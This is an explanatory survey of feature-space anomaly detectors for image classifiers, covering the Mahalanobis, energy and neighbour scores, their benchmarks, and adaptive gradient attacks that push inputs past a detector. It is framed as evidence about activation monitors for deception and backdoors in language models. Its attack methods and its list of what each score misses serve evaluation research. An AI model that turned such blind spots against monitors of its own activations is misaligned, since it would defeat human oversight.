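# Feature-Space Anomaly Detectors Under Adaptive Attack, and What Their Record Predicts for Monitors of Language Models

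## What is a feature-space anomaly detector, and what counts as a fair test of one?

A feature-space anomaly detector flags unusual inputs to a neural network using the network's features, or activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The detector combines these numbers into a single score for how much the input differs from the network's training data, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Most research on these detectors concerns image classifiers, where they are meant to address a well-known failure. A classifier shown a picture of something outside its training data will still assign it to one of its classes, often with high confidence.

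An internal-state monitor applies the same idea to language models. It reads a model's activations as the model runs and flags signs of, for example, deception or a backdoor (planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present). The record of image detectors might be relevant to these monitors because both score numbers that a network computes from its input, and researchers have spent years testing image detectors against inputs chosen to evade them.

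### From pixels to a confident answer

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, holds 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object, including aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The classifier passes these numbers through a stack of layers. A typical layer computes ReLU(A·h + b), which means it multiplies the previous layer's output h by a matrix of learned weights A, adds a learned offset b, and replaces every negative result with zero. The layers before the last are called hidden layers, and their outputs are the features. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck give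 cat a probability of 94%, and raising the cat logit to 7 increases that to 99%.

That last step causes much of the overconfidence. The probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, which leaves none for "none of these". The exponential also grows fast, so a small change in the logits can shift the probabilities a lot, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

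A theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) also supports this. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. As an input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, the fastest-rising one pulls away from the rest, and the softmax probability of its class tends to 100%. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the region.

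Pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues concede that the theorem does not directly apply to images. The effect still mostly holds. They scaled up noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. The problem is milder on ordinary photographs. The same network's average confidence was 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes.

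Confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, but not by enough to take the number at face value. Hendrycks and Gimpel used this drop to build the simplest detector, which flags an input when its highest softmax probability is low. Their digit classifier was 91% confident about noise, but it gave a randomly chosen digit higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

A detector may benefit from reading the features because the softmax output leaves out much of what they contain. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, called that output "label-overfitted". It measures how far an input lies from the boundary between classes, and an input can lie far on the truck side of that boundary without resembling any truck. *CORE* (2026) makes the same point algebraically. The logits are W·z,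 where z is the final layer of features and W is a matrix of weights. With several hundred features and only ten logits, most of what z contains never reaches the output, so two pictures with the same logits can have quite different features. A detector that reads z directly may be able to tell them apart.

The best-known example is the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far z lies from the typical features of the nearest class. The energy score combines all the logits into one number. The term "feature-space detector" can reasonably cover both, since the network computes its logits directly from its features, though some researchers would call only the Mahalanobis score "feature-based".

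*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects to the whole approach because whether an input's features are far from those of the training data is a different question from whether the input came from a different source. The answers differ when the network never learned the feature that would separate the two sources. A network trained only to tell cats from trucks does not have to learn what distinguishes a cat from a fox, so a fox's features may well be close to those of cats. The paper calls the resulting errors irreducible, which seems right, because a better distance measure cannot recover information that the features lack.

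### Near and far

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the kind of data the model was trained to handle, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For image classifiers, researchers usually decide this by whether the image belongs to one of the classifier's classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a classifier that has a dog class, even though many detectors flag such images.

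Some OOD inputs are much harder to detect than others. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the benchmark that *OpenOOD v1.5* extends, calls a dataset near-OOD if it differs from the training data only in content, and far-OOD if it also differs obviously in style. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes such as sunflowers and turtles, CIFAR-10 is near-OOD because its classes are different but its pictures look similar. Both datasets were drawn from the same larger collection of tiny photographs. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN) is far-OOD because house numbers differ from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles in both content and style. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this split for CIFAR.

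The near task is hard for people too. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) tried it themselves, picking CIFAR-10 images out of a mixture with CIFAR-100, and scored an AUROC of 96% (a measure explained below). They offer this as a rough estimate, not as the best a person could do.

To build a clean test, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 pictures from one near-OOD dataset because their content overlapped with CIFAR. They also excluded two popular datasets whose images had visible resizing artefacts, which a detector can pick up regardless of content. For ImageNet, a much larger dataset with a thousand classes, they found no sensible way to define "near" by meaning, so they sorted the OOD datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. This is workable, but it makes the claim that near-OOD is harder partly true by construction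 for ImageNet.

Zhang and colleagues also complain that several methods were tuned on the OOD test data. They count the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues among these, although Lee and colleagues reported that it did about as well when tuned on in-distribution data alone. In deployment, nobody has a sample of the anomalies to come, so a detector tuned on the test anomalies gets an inflated score.

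### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR@95

All these detectors have the same form. A function S gives each input a score, with higher meaning more anomalous, and the detector flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose five normal inputs and five anomalies get these scores:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | normal | normal | normal | normal | anomaly | anomaly | normal | anomaly | anomaly | anomaly |

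With the threshold at 5, the detector catches every anomaly but wrongly flags one normal input, the one at 7. With the threshold at 8, it raises no false alarms but misses the anomalies at 5 and 6.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the detector's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the share of anomalies the detector flags against the share of normal inputs it flags as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so guessing gives 0.5. The table has five anomalies and five normal inputs, which make 25 pairs. The anomalies at 5 and 6 each outscore four normal inputs, and the other three outscore all five, so the anomaly scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs and the AUROC is 0.92.

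FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of anomalies a detector accepts at a single threshold, set so that it accepts at least 95% of normal inputs. With only five normal inputs, 95% means all five, so the threshold must be above 7. The detector then also accepts the anomalies at 5 and 6, which makes FPR@95 40%.

A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and a poor FPR@95, and the gap is often wider in practice. When Hein and colleagues used confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, the AUROC was 0.85, but 78% of the house numbers passed at the 95% threshold.

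FPR@95 is easy to misread because papers define it differently. The definition above, which Yang and colleagues use, treats normal inputs as the "positives". Zhang and colleagues treat anomalies as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. On the ten scores in the table, their definition gives 20% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

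Plain accuracy is worse than either measure because anomalies are usually rare. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Rarity also makes false alarms a bigger problem. In the same example, a detector that flags 5% of normal inputs would raise about fifty false alarms for each real anomaly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) ask researchers to report, at a minimum, the share of attacks a detector catches when it flags only 1% of normal inputs.

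### Attacks on a classifier, and on its detector

None of these numbers measures how well the detector works against someone trying to beat it. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. The size of the alteration is usually measured as the number of pixels changed, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, or the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget is the largest alteration the attacker is allowed to make. If that budget is 8/255 per pixel value, the attacker can change each of the image's 3,072 values by up to eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, about 3% of the range.

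To find a good alteration, attackers borrow the machinery of training. Training computes a gradient: how the network's error would change with a small change to each weight. The attacker leaves the weights alone and computes how the error would change with each pixel. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats one update, which Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, write in essentially this form:

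δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x + δ)) )

Here x is the original image, δ the alteration so far, L the quantity the attacker wants to raise, and α the step size. The sign of the gradient shows whether to brighten or darken each pixel, and Π brings the result back inside the budget. Carlini and Wagner's own attack minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′), the squared distance from the original plus a penalty for failing to fool the network. It sets no budget in advance, so it measures how large a change the attacker needed, rather than the success rate that the fixed-budget attack measures.

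To attack a detector, the attacker adds the detector's score to the loss that the attack optimizes. This can be done with a feature-space score because a distance or a sum of exponentials is about as easy to differentiate as a softmax. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, stress that their alterations target the detector and not the classifier behind it.

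An attacker can push the score in either direction. Chen and colleagues illustrate both with a car that reads traffic signs. An attacker can alter the image of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it a stop sign, or alter the image of a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it and the car does not stop. Lyons Keenan and colleagues call these OOD→ID and ID→OOD attacks, where OOD means out-of-distribution and ID means in-distribution. The first lowers an anomaly's score below the threshold, and the second raises a normal input's score above it, both within the attacker's budget. A detector can resist one and fail against the other, so a result means little unless the reader knows which attack the researchers ran. Running both at once makes detection harder, because the normal inputs and the anomalies then move towards each other.

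Researchers also disagree about what should count as an anomaly. Lee and colleagues wanted a single detector to flag both OOD images and adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues hold that a slightly altered image of a cat is still an image of a cat, so a detector of OOD inputs should let it through. Detecting adversarial images is therefore a separate task from detecting OOD images, even when the same score is used for both.

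### What the attacker knows

A test's difficulty depends most on what the attacker knows about the detector. Carlini and Wagner examined ten published detectors using three levels of attacker knowledge.

- A zero-knowledge adversary attacks the classifier without being aware that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge adversary knows what kind of detector is in use and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
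- A perfect-knowledge adversary has the detector's parameters as well, and can run gradient attacks on classifier and detector together.

An adaptive adversary knows about the detector and designs the attack to pass it. The term covers adversaries with either limited or perfect knowledge. Ordinary OOD benchmarks are a weaker test than any of the three levels because nobody has altered the images.

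The limited-knowledge test addresses the concern that perfect knowledge may give the attacker too much. The attacker trains a substitute detector in the same way on different data, attacks the substitute, and tries the resulting images on the real detector. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models. The test is worth running only on a detector that catches zero-knowledge attacks but fails against perfect-knowledge ones, because otherwise the result can be inferred from the easier or the harder test.

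Carlini and Wagner ask anyone who proposes a detector to show that it withstands a strong, many-step attack designed with full knowledge of the detector, and to test it on more than handwritten digits, which they found to be a misleadingly easy case. A successful attack proves that the detector can fail within the attacker's budget, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the detector is robust, because the attacker may have optimised the wrong quantity. Carlini and Wagner report that the obvious choice of loss often makes a detector look much more robust than it is. Chen and colleagues state formally that the error rate under any particular attack is only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, because nobody can check every permitted alteration of an image.

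## How do the Mahalanobis, energy and related scores work?

All the scores in this section can be added to a trained classifier. Each turns the final-layer features z, or the logits, into a single number. The scores differ mainly in their assumptions about what z looks like for a normal input, and many of their weaknesses come from those assumptions.

### One Gaussian per class

Lee and colleagues assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, which is a bell curve extended to several hundred dimensions. Class c has its own mean μ_c, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread in each direction. To fit this model, the defender runs the training images through the network and averages the features of each class to get μ_c. The defender then subtracts from each image's features the mean of its own class and pools the deviations:

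Σ = average over all training images of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ

The squared Mahalanobis distance from z to class c is

d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

and the Gaussian's density at z is proportional to exp(−½ d_c(z)). The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class, M(x) = min_c d_c(z), so it is high when z would be improbable under every class. (Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front and call the result a confidence score.)

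Why Gaussians, and why a shared Σ? The argument starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of class c as proportional to β_c · exp(−½ d_c(z)), where β_c is the share of inputs that belong to class c. Expanding the distance gives three terms:

d_c(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

Every class has the same Σ, so the first term is the same for every class and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. This leaves μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z plus a constant for each class inside the exponential. That is a weight vector times the features plus an offset, so Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax classifier.

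The detector needs the converse, that a softmax classifier has Gaussian features, but this doesn't follow because many other feature distributions are compatible with the same softmax. Lee and colleagues claim only that the features of a trained classifier "might also follow" such Gaussians. As evidence, they assigned each test image to the class with the smallest d_c and found this about as accurate as the network's own softmax. But that test only compares an image's distances to the different classes, so the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z cancels there too. The test therefore can't check this term, which the detector relies on.

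### A worked example

The distance is a sum over the eigenvectors of Σ, the directions in which the features vary independently of each other. Each direction contributes the squared deviation from the class mean, divided by the variance in that direction. A small deviation therefore adds a lot to the distance in a direction where normal inputs hardly vary.

Suppose there are only two features and two equally common classes, A with mean (0, 0) and B with mean (4, 0). Within each class, the variance is 1 along the first feature and 0.01 along the second. The point (1, 0.5) has a distance to A of 1²/1 + 0.5²/0.01 = 1 + 25 = 26 and a distance to B of 9 + 25 = 34. Its score is the smaller of these, 26. The point (2, 0) has a distance of 4 to both classes, so it scores 4. In straight-line distance, the first point is closer to A's mean, at 1.1 compared with 2 for the second. But if the Gaussian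 model is right, about 14% of class A's members have a distance to A above 4, and only about two in a million have one above 26.

A softmax classifier built from the same Gaussians ranks the two points in the opposite order. It gives (1, 0.5) a 98% probability of belonging to A, and it gives each class 50% at (2, 0), which lies on the boundary. The second feature doesn't affect these probabilities because both classes have the same mean on it. A detector based on softmax confidence would flag (2, 0) first and pass (1, 0.5).

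### Pre-processing and layer weights

Lee and colleagues added two further steps. The first is input pre-processing, which moves the image slightly in the direction that lowers its score before scoring it:

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ M(x))

This is one step of the gradient attack from the previous section, with the defender running it on every input. The idea comes from ODIN, an earlier detector that takes the same kind of step to raise the softmax confidence. ODIN also divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax. The step makes every input look more normal, so it improves detection only if the effect is larger for normal inputs than for anomalies. Lee and colleagues found that it was, but did not prove that it must be.

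The second addition is a weighted sum over layers. The defender fits means and a covariance matrix at each of several layers, computes a distance M_ℓ at each layer ℓ, and uses α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … as the score. Early layers respond to texture and colour, which the last layer may no longer encode. In Lee and colleagues' tests, some early layers separated the anomalies better than the final one did.

They measured each part's contribution using a ResNet (a standard image network) trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the anomalies. The middle column below gives the true negative rate, which is 100% minus FPR@95.

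| Detector | House numbers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.47% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.55% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.51% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis with pre-processing | 92.26% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis with layer weights | 91.45% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.42% | 0.991 |

The plain distance beats softmax confidence but loses clearly to ODIN. Most of the headline result comes from the two additions, which Lee and colleagues tuned on a validation set of 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they tested on. They used this set to choose ε and to fit the layer weights α by logistic regression, so the weighting step is a small classifier trained to distinguish house numbers from normal images.

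To see how much that mattered, they repeated the tuning with adversarial images instead of real anomalies. In 13 of their 18 combinations of network and datasets, the true negative rate changed by less than five percentage points. It fell from 96.4% to 75.8% on the combination in the table, and from 91.9% to 41.9% with the same kind of network trained on CIFAR-100. Their conclusion that the method can do without sample anomalies holds on most of these benchmarks but fails badly on a few.

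Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, made this test harsher by fitting the weights on one kind of anomaly and testing on another. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, weights fitted on images of house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.43 on LSUN, a dataset of photographed scenes, which is worse than guessing. Weights fitted on LSUN itself gave 0.98. Müller and Hein (2025) report in *Mahalanobis++* that researchers have since mostly dropped the layer sum and use only the features just before the logits.

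### Which directions carry the signal

Kamoi and Kobayashi mainly wanted to know why the score works. They considered the shared covariance implausible because a softmax classifier mostly compares the angles of feature vectors. This tends to stretch each class along its own ray from the origin, and clusters stretched in different directions cannot all have the same Σ.

They took the 512 features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet and ranked the independent directions by how much the training features varied along them. A classifier using only the top nine directions was 94.1% accurate, as good as one using all 512, while a classifier using the other 503 was only 20.5% accurate. Yet those 503 directions were more useful for detecting house numbers. The Mahalanobis score restricted to them had an AUROC of 0.94, the same as the full score, compared with 0.88 for the top nine. They also fitted one Gaussian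 to all the training features, ignoring the classes, and this did just as well.

So the score's success on this benchmark has little to do with its derivation from the softmax. Images of house numbers shifted the features in directions that vary little among normal images and that the classifier hardly uses, like the second feature in the worked example. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the Mahalanobis score and ODIN rely on different information, and found that combining them usually worked better than using either alone.

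But house numbers are far-OOD for CIFAR-10. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examined a near-OOD case, with CIFAR-10 images as anomalies for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. These anomalies stood out in the 120 directions with the most variance rather than the least. They looked like normal inputs in the remaining directions, and including those directions in the score obscured the difference.

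If the Gaussian model holds, each direction adds 1 on average to the Mahalanobis score of a normal input. With 512 directions, a normal input scores about 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An anomaly that is three standard deviations out in a single direction adds about 9 to its score, which is well within the noise from the other 511.

The fix that Ren and colleagues propose is the relative Mahalanobis score. The defender fits one more Gaussian to all the training data regardless of class, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, and subtracts the distance to it:

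M_rel(x) = min_c d_c(z) − d₀(z)

Up to constants, the relative score is a likelihood ratio that measures how much better the best class fits the features than the training data as a whole does. In a direction where the classes do not differ, the class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are nearly the same, so noise in that direction adds about equally to both distances and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Ren and colleagues checked this on simulated data in which the anomalies differed from the normal inputs in only one dimension. The plain score had an AUROC of 0.83, and the relative score separated the two groups perfectly.

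The subtraction has a drawback, which the worked example shows. The overall Gaussian there has mean (2, 0), variance 5 along the first feature (1 within each class plus 4 from the gap between the means) and 0.01 along the second. The point (1, 0.5) is at a distance of 0.2 + 25 = 25.2 from it, so its relative score is 26 − 25.2 = 0.8. The point (2, 0) is at a distance of 0, so its relative score stays at 4. The relative score reverses the ranking of the two points because it discards everything along the second feature. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, directions of that kind revealed the house numbers as anomalies.

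The directions a defender should keep depend on both the anomalies and the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that choosing directions with access to the anomalies raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, across four networks trained on ImageNet. But the best directions for one set of anomalies made detection of others worse. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared many pretrained vision models and found that, even for the same kind of anomaly, some need only a few directions for good detection and others need most of them. In one model, nearly all the detection performance came from the low-variance directions.

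Taking the minimum over classes also discards every distance but the smallest, so *MahaVar (2026)* adds a measure of how much an input's distances to the class means vary. In the worked example, a point at A's mean has distances of 0 and 16, while (2, 0) has 4 and 4. One would expect the first pattern from a member of a class, but not the second.

### Feature length

The other well-known repair addresses the length of z. In a Gaussian with hundreds of dimensions, nearly all points lie at about the same distance from the origin, so the Gaussian model predicts that feature vectors within a class have similar lengths. Müller and Hein found that in many networks trained on ImageNet, the lengths vary far more than the model predicts, both within and between classes.

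This makes the shared covariance inaccurate. Suppose one class has a standard deviation of 1 in some direction and an equally large class has a standard deviation of 3. The pooled variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. If an input is four units from the tighter class's mean in that direction, the offset should add 16 to its squared distance, but with the pooled variance it adds only 3.2.

In the networks where detection was poor, Müller and Hein found that the score largely rose with feature length, whether or not the input was an anomaly. Detection got worse when they artificially shortened the features of OOD images. Some images have short features naturally. For example, an all-black or single-colour image produces weak activations throughout the network and therefore short features, so its plain score is often low enough to pass as normal.

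To fix this, Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector z by its length ‖z‖ before estimating the means and covariance and before scoring a new input. Every feature vector then lies on a sphere of radius 1, so only its direction affects the score. This step made the spreads of the classes more alike in most of the networks examined. The exceptions were some vision transformers trained with a particular mix of data augmentation and regularisation. Normalising did not help these models, whose feature lengths already behaved much as the Gaussian model predicts.

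Janiak and colleagues adjust the strength of the normalization by dividing the features by a power of their length, z / ‖z‖^β, so that β = 0 gives the original score and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied from model to model. They choose it using only measurements of the normal data, which avoids the problem with Lee and colleagues' layer weights.

### The energy score

The energy score skips the Gaussians and works on the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it for logits f₁, …, f_K as

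E(x) = −log( exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K) )

The name comes from physics, where the same expression gives the free energy of a system. The sum inside the logarithm is the one that the softmax divides by. The largest softmax probability is exp(f_max) divided by that sum, so taking logarithms gives

log(max softmax) = f_max + E(x)

A normal input tends to have a large top logit and therefore a low energy. These two largely cancel in the softmax, which removes information about the overall size of the logits.

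In the previous section's example, the logits were 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck. The softmax gives cat 94%, and the energy is −log(148.4 + 7.4 + 2.7) = −5.07. A second image with logits 9, 6 and 5 also gets 94% for cat, because the gaps between the logits are the same, but its energy is −9.07. The first image has a higher energy, which marks it as more anomalous. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a CIFAR-10 classifier's softmax confidences were 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an image of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

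Replacing softmax confidence with energy lowered the average FPR@95 across six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0% for a CIFAR-10 network, without retraining or tuning. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on the house-number and texture datasets. Energy therefore helped at the commonly used 95% threshold but did not rank anomalies much better overall. On CIFAR-100, energy reduced FPR@95 by less, from 80.4% to 73.6%, and the Mahalanobis detector did considerably better, at 54.0%.

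Liu and colleagues also describe energies as "provably aligned with the density of inputs", which seems too strong. A classifier's training loss depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding 4 to every logit of an image lowers its energy by 4 but leaves the loss unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that training still lowers the energy of training inputs, because it pushes up the correct logit and that logit dominates the sum. This tendency is plausible, but the loss does not guarantee it.

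Lee and colleagues' model gives another way to see the gap. If the features really were Gaussian with a shared covariance, and the logits took the form derived earlier, then

E(x) = −log p(z) − ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + constant

where p(z) is the density of the training features. The energy would equal the negative log density with one piece missing, and the missing piece is the same term that cancelled in the softmax. In the worked example, that term is the only place where the second feature appears. The points (1, 0.5) and (1, 50) therefore have the same energy, although the second is hundreds of standard deviations from anything in the training data.

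The defender can also train the network to widen the energy gap. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the network on its normal data plus a large collection of unrelated web images, with a penalty whenever a normal image's energy rose above one margin or an unrelated image's energy fell below another. The average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 dropped to 3.3%, with no loss of classification accuracy. An older method called outlier exposure, which trains the softmax to be uncertain on the same unrelated images, reached 8.5%. How well these results carry over to future anomalies depends on how well the unrelated images represent them. Training on unrelated images may also make the network less accurate on altered versions of images from its own classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* finds that outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on such images by more than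 ten percentage points.

### Density and neighbour scores

Several other scores avoid assuming any particular shape for the training features and compare z with the stored features of individual training images.

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts (2017)* uses a kernel density estimate, which averages exp(−‖z − z_i‖² / σ²) over the training images i of the class that the network predicted. Each training image contributes almost 1 if its features z_i are very close to z and almost 0 if they are far away. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the contribution falls with distance. A low average means that z lies in a sparse region, which counts as anomalous.

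Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2018 for detecting adversarial images, measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from z. Doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours in a flat sheet of points and eight times as many in a solid block. LID estimates this growth rate from the distances r₁, …, r_k to the k nearest training features, as minus one divided by the average of log(r_i / r_k). The idea is that an attack moves an image off the thin surface where real images lie, so that its neighbours surround it in more directions and its LID rises.

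The nearest-neighbour score from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors (2022)* is the simplest of the three. It normalises every feature vector to length 1 and uses the distance from z to its k-th nearest training feature. It makes no assumption about the shape of the classes, but it drops the Mahalanobis score's weighting by variance, so a deviation of 0.5 counts the same in a direction where normal inputs barely vary as in one where they vary widely. The defender also has to store and search training features, whereas the Mahalanobis score needs only the class means and one matrix.

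### What the formulas miss

Most of these scores are insensitive by construction to some change in the features. The energy score and softmax confidence miss any change that leaves the logits the same. The relative Mahalanobis score is largely insensitive to directions in which the classes do not differ. Rescaling the feature vector z does not change the Mahalanobis++ or nearest-neighbour score. The plain Mahalanobis score is sensitive to every direction, but because there are hundreds of them, it can easily miss a change confined to a few.

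Logit scores also confuse ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier's confidence in any one label is rightly low. These images are in-distribution, yet *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that logit-based detectors could barely tell them from real anomalies, with an AUROC of around 0.6. The detectors also failed on pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of ImageNet's classes. The classifiers' confidence was as high on these pictures as on normal images, and detection was close to chance.

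None of these scores, including energy, can catch an anomaly whose features match those of the training data, like the fox in the previous section. The same paper tested the Mahalanobis score on a network trained on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

To estimate how common this is, the paper trained a linear classifier on features from both normal images and anomalies, giving it information that real detectors lack. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a hard set of ImageNet anomalies stayed below 0.95. The paper counts the gap between this score and a perfect 1 as irreducible error. However, the result only shows a limit for linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier trained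 on the same features might do somewhat better.

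## How well do these detectors do on near-OOD images when nobody attacks?

On near-OOD benchmarks, the scores from the previous section are useful but unreliable, and the best one depends on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods under the same conditions. The table gives the AUROCs they report with standard ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for softmax confidence and the four main scores.

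| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |

All five detectors do worse on near-OOD images, and the gap is much wider on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour score leads on CIFAR-10 but falls behind plain softmax confidence on near-OOD ImageNet, where the relative Mahalanobis score is ahead by one percentage point. On CIFAR-100, energy scores slightly higher than relative Mahalanobis on near-OOD images (0.809 to 0.802) but lower on far-OOD images (0.798 to 0.829).

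Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every benchmark, and this remains true when methods beyond the five in the table are included. ASH, which trims the features before computing an energy-like score, was the best method on ImageNet, scoring 0.782 on near-OOD images and 0.957 on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10 it scored only 0.753 and 0.785, well below softmax confidence.

The plain Mahalanobis score is barely better than guessing on near-OOD ImageNet, which is surprising given the AUROC of 0.991 that Lee and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The version that combines several layers does worse, with AUROCs of 0.497 on near-OOD ImageNet and 0.463 on near-OOD CIFAR-100. This time, the anomalies used for tuning came from different classes than the test anomalies.

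They also tried a harder test that counts blurred, noisy and restyled images of known classes as normal. On near-OOD ImageNet, the AUROC of most methods was more than 10% lower on this test.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) records the lowest and highest value of each feature within a cluster of training images, and scores an input by counting how many of its features fall outside these ranges. This method doesn't assume that features are Gaussian, and it doesn't need to store every training image's features.

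### Pretraining on more data

Changing the network has improved detection more than changing the score. The CIFAR classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark were trained only on CIFAR. In 2021, Fort and colleagues instead started with vision transformers already trained on ImageNet-21k, an image collection with about 21,000 classes. Vision transformers are image networks with the same basic architecture as language models. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, these networks detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC near 0.98, better than the 96% the researchers scored by eye on the same task.

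This is probably because pretraining teaches distinctions that CIFAR-100 doesn't require. CIFAR-100 has wolves and foxes but no dogs, whereas ImageNet-21k includes many breeds of dog, and the network retains some of what it learned about them after fine-tuning. But because the network saw dogs during pretraining, the result is less impressive than it looks, and it is weaker evidence of how well the detector would do on objects missing from both datasets.

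The network doesn't have to be large. Müller and Hein tested CIFAR-100 classifiers on six OOD datasets. At the 95% threshold, the plain Mahalanobis detector accepted an average of 79% of the anomalies with a small ResNet and 26% with a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Architecture alone doesn't explain the difference. When Zhang and colleagues compared vision transformers and ResNets trained on ordinary ImageNet, the transformers had no clear advantage. DINOv2, pretrained on far more images, did much better than an ImageNet-trained transformer of the same size.

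### Mahalanobis++ on 44 networks

Müller and Hein also tested 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers on the five OOD datasets from Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark. Mahalanobis++, which is the Mahalanobis score computed on normalised features, had a mean FPR@95 of 34.9%, compared with 42.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score. Normalising the features also lowered the mean for the relative Mahalanobis score, from 41.8% to 38.9%. The energy score averaged 53.0% and the nearest-neighbour score 48.9%. Mahalanobis++ was the best of 16 scores on 30 of the classifiers, and it beat the plain Mahalanobis score on all but three of the 44.

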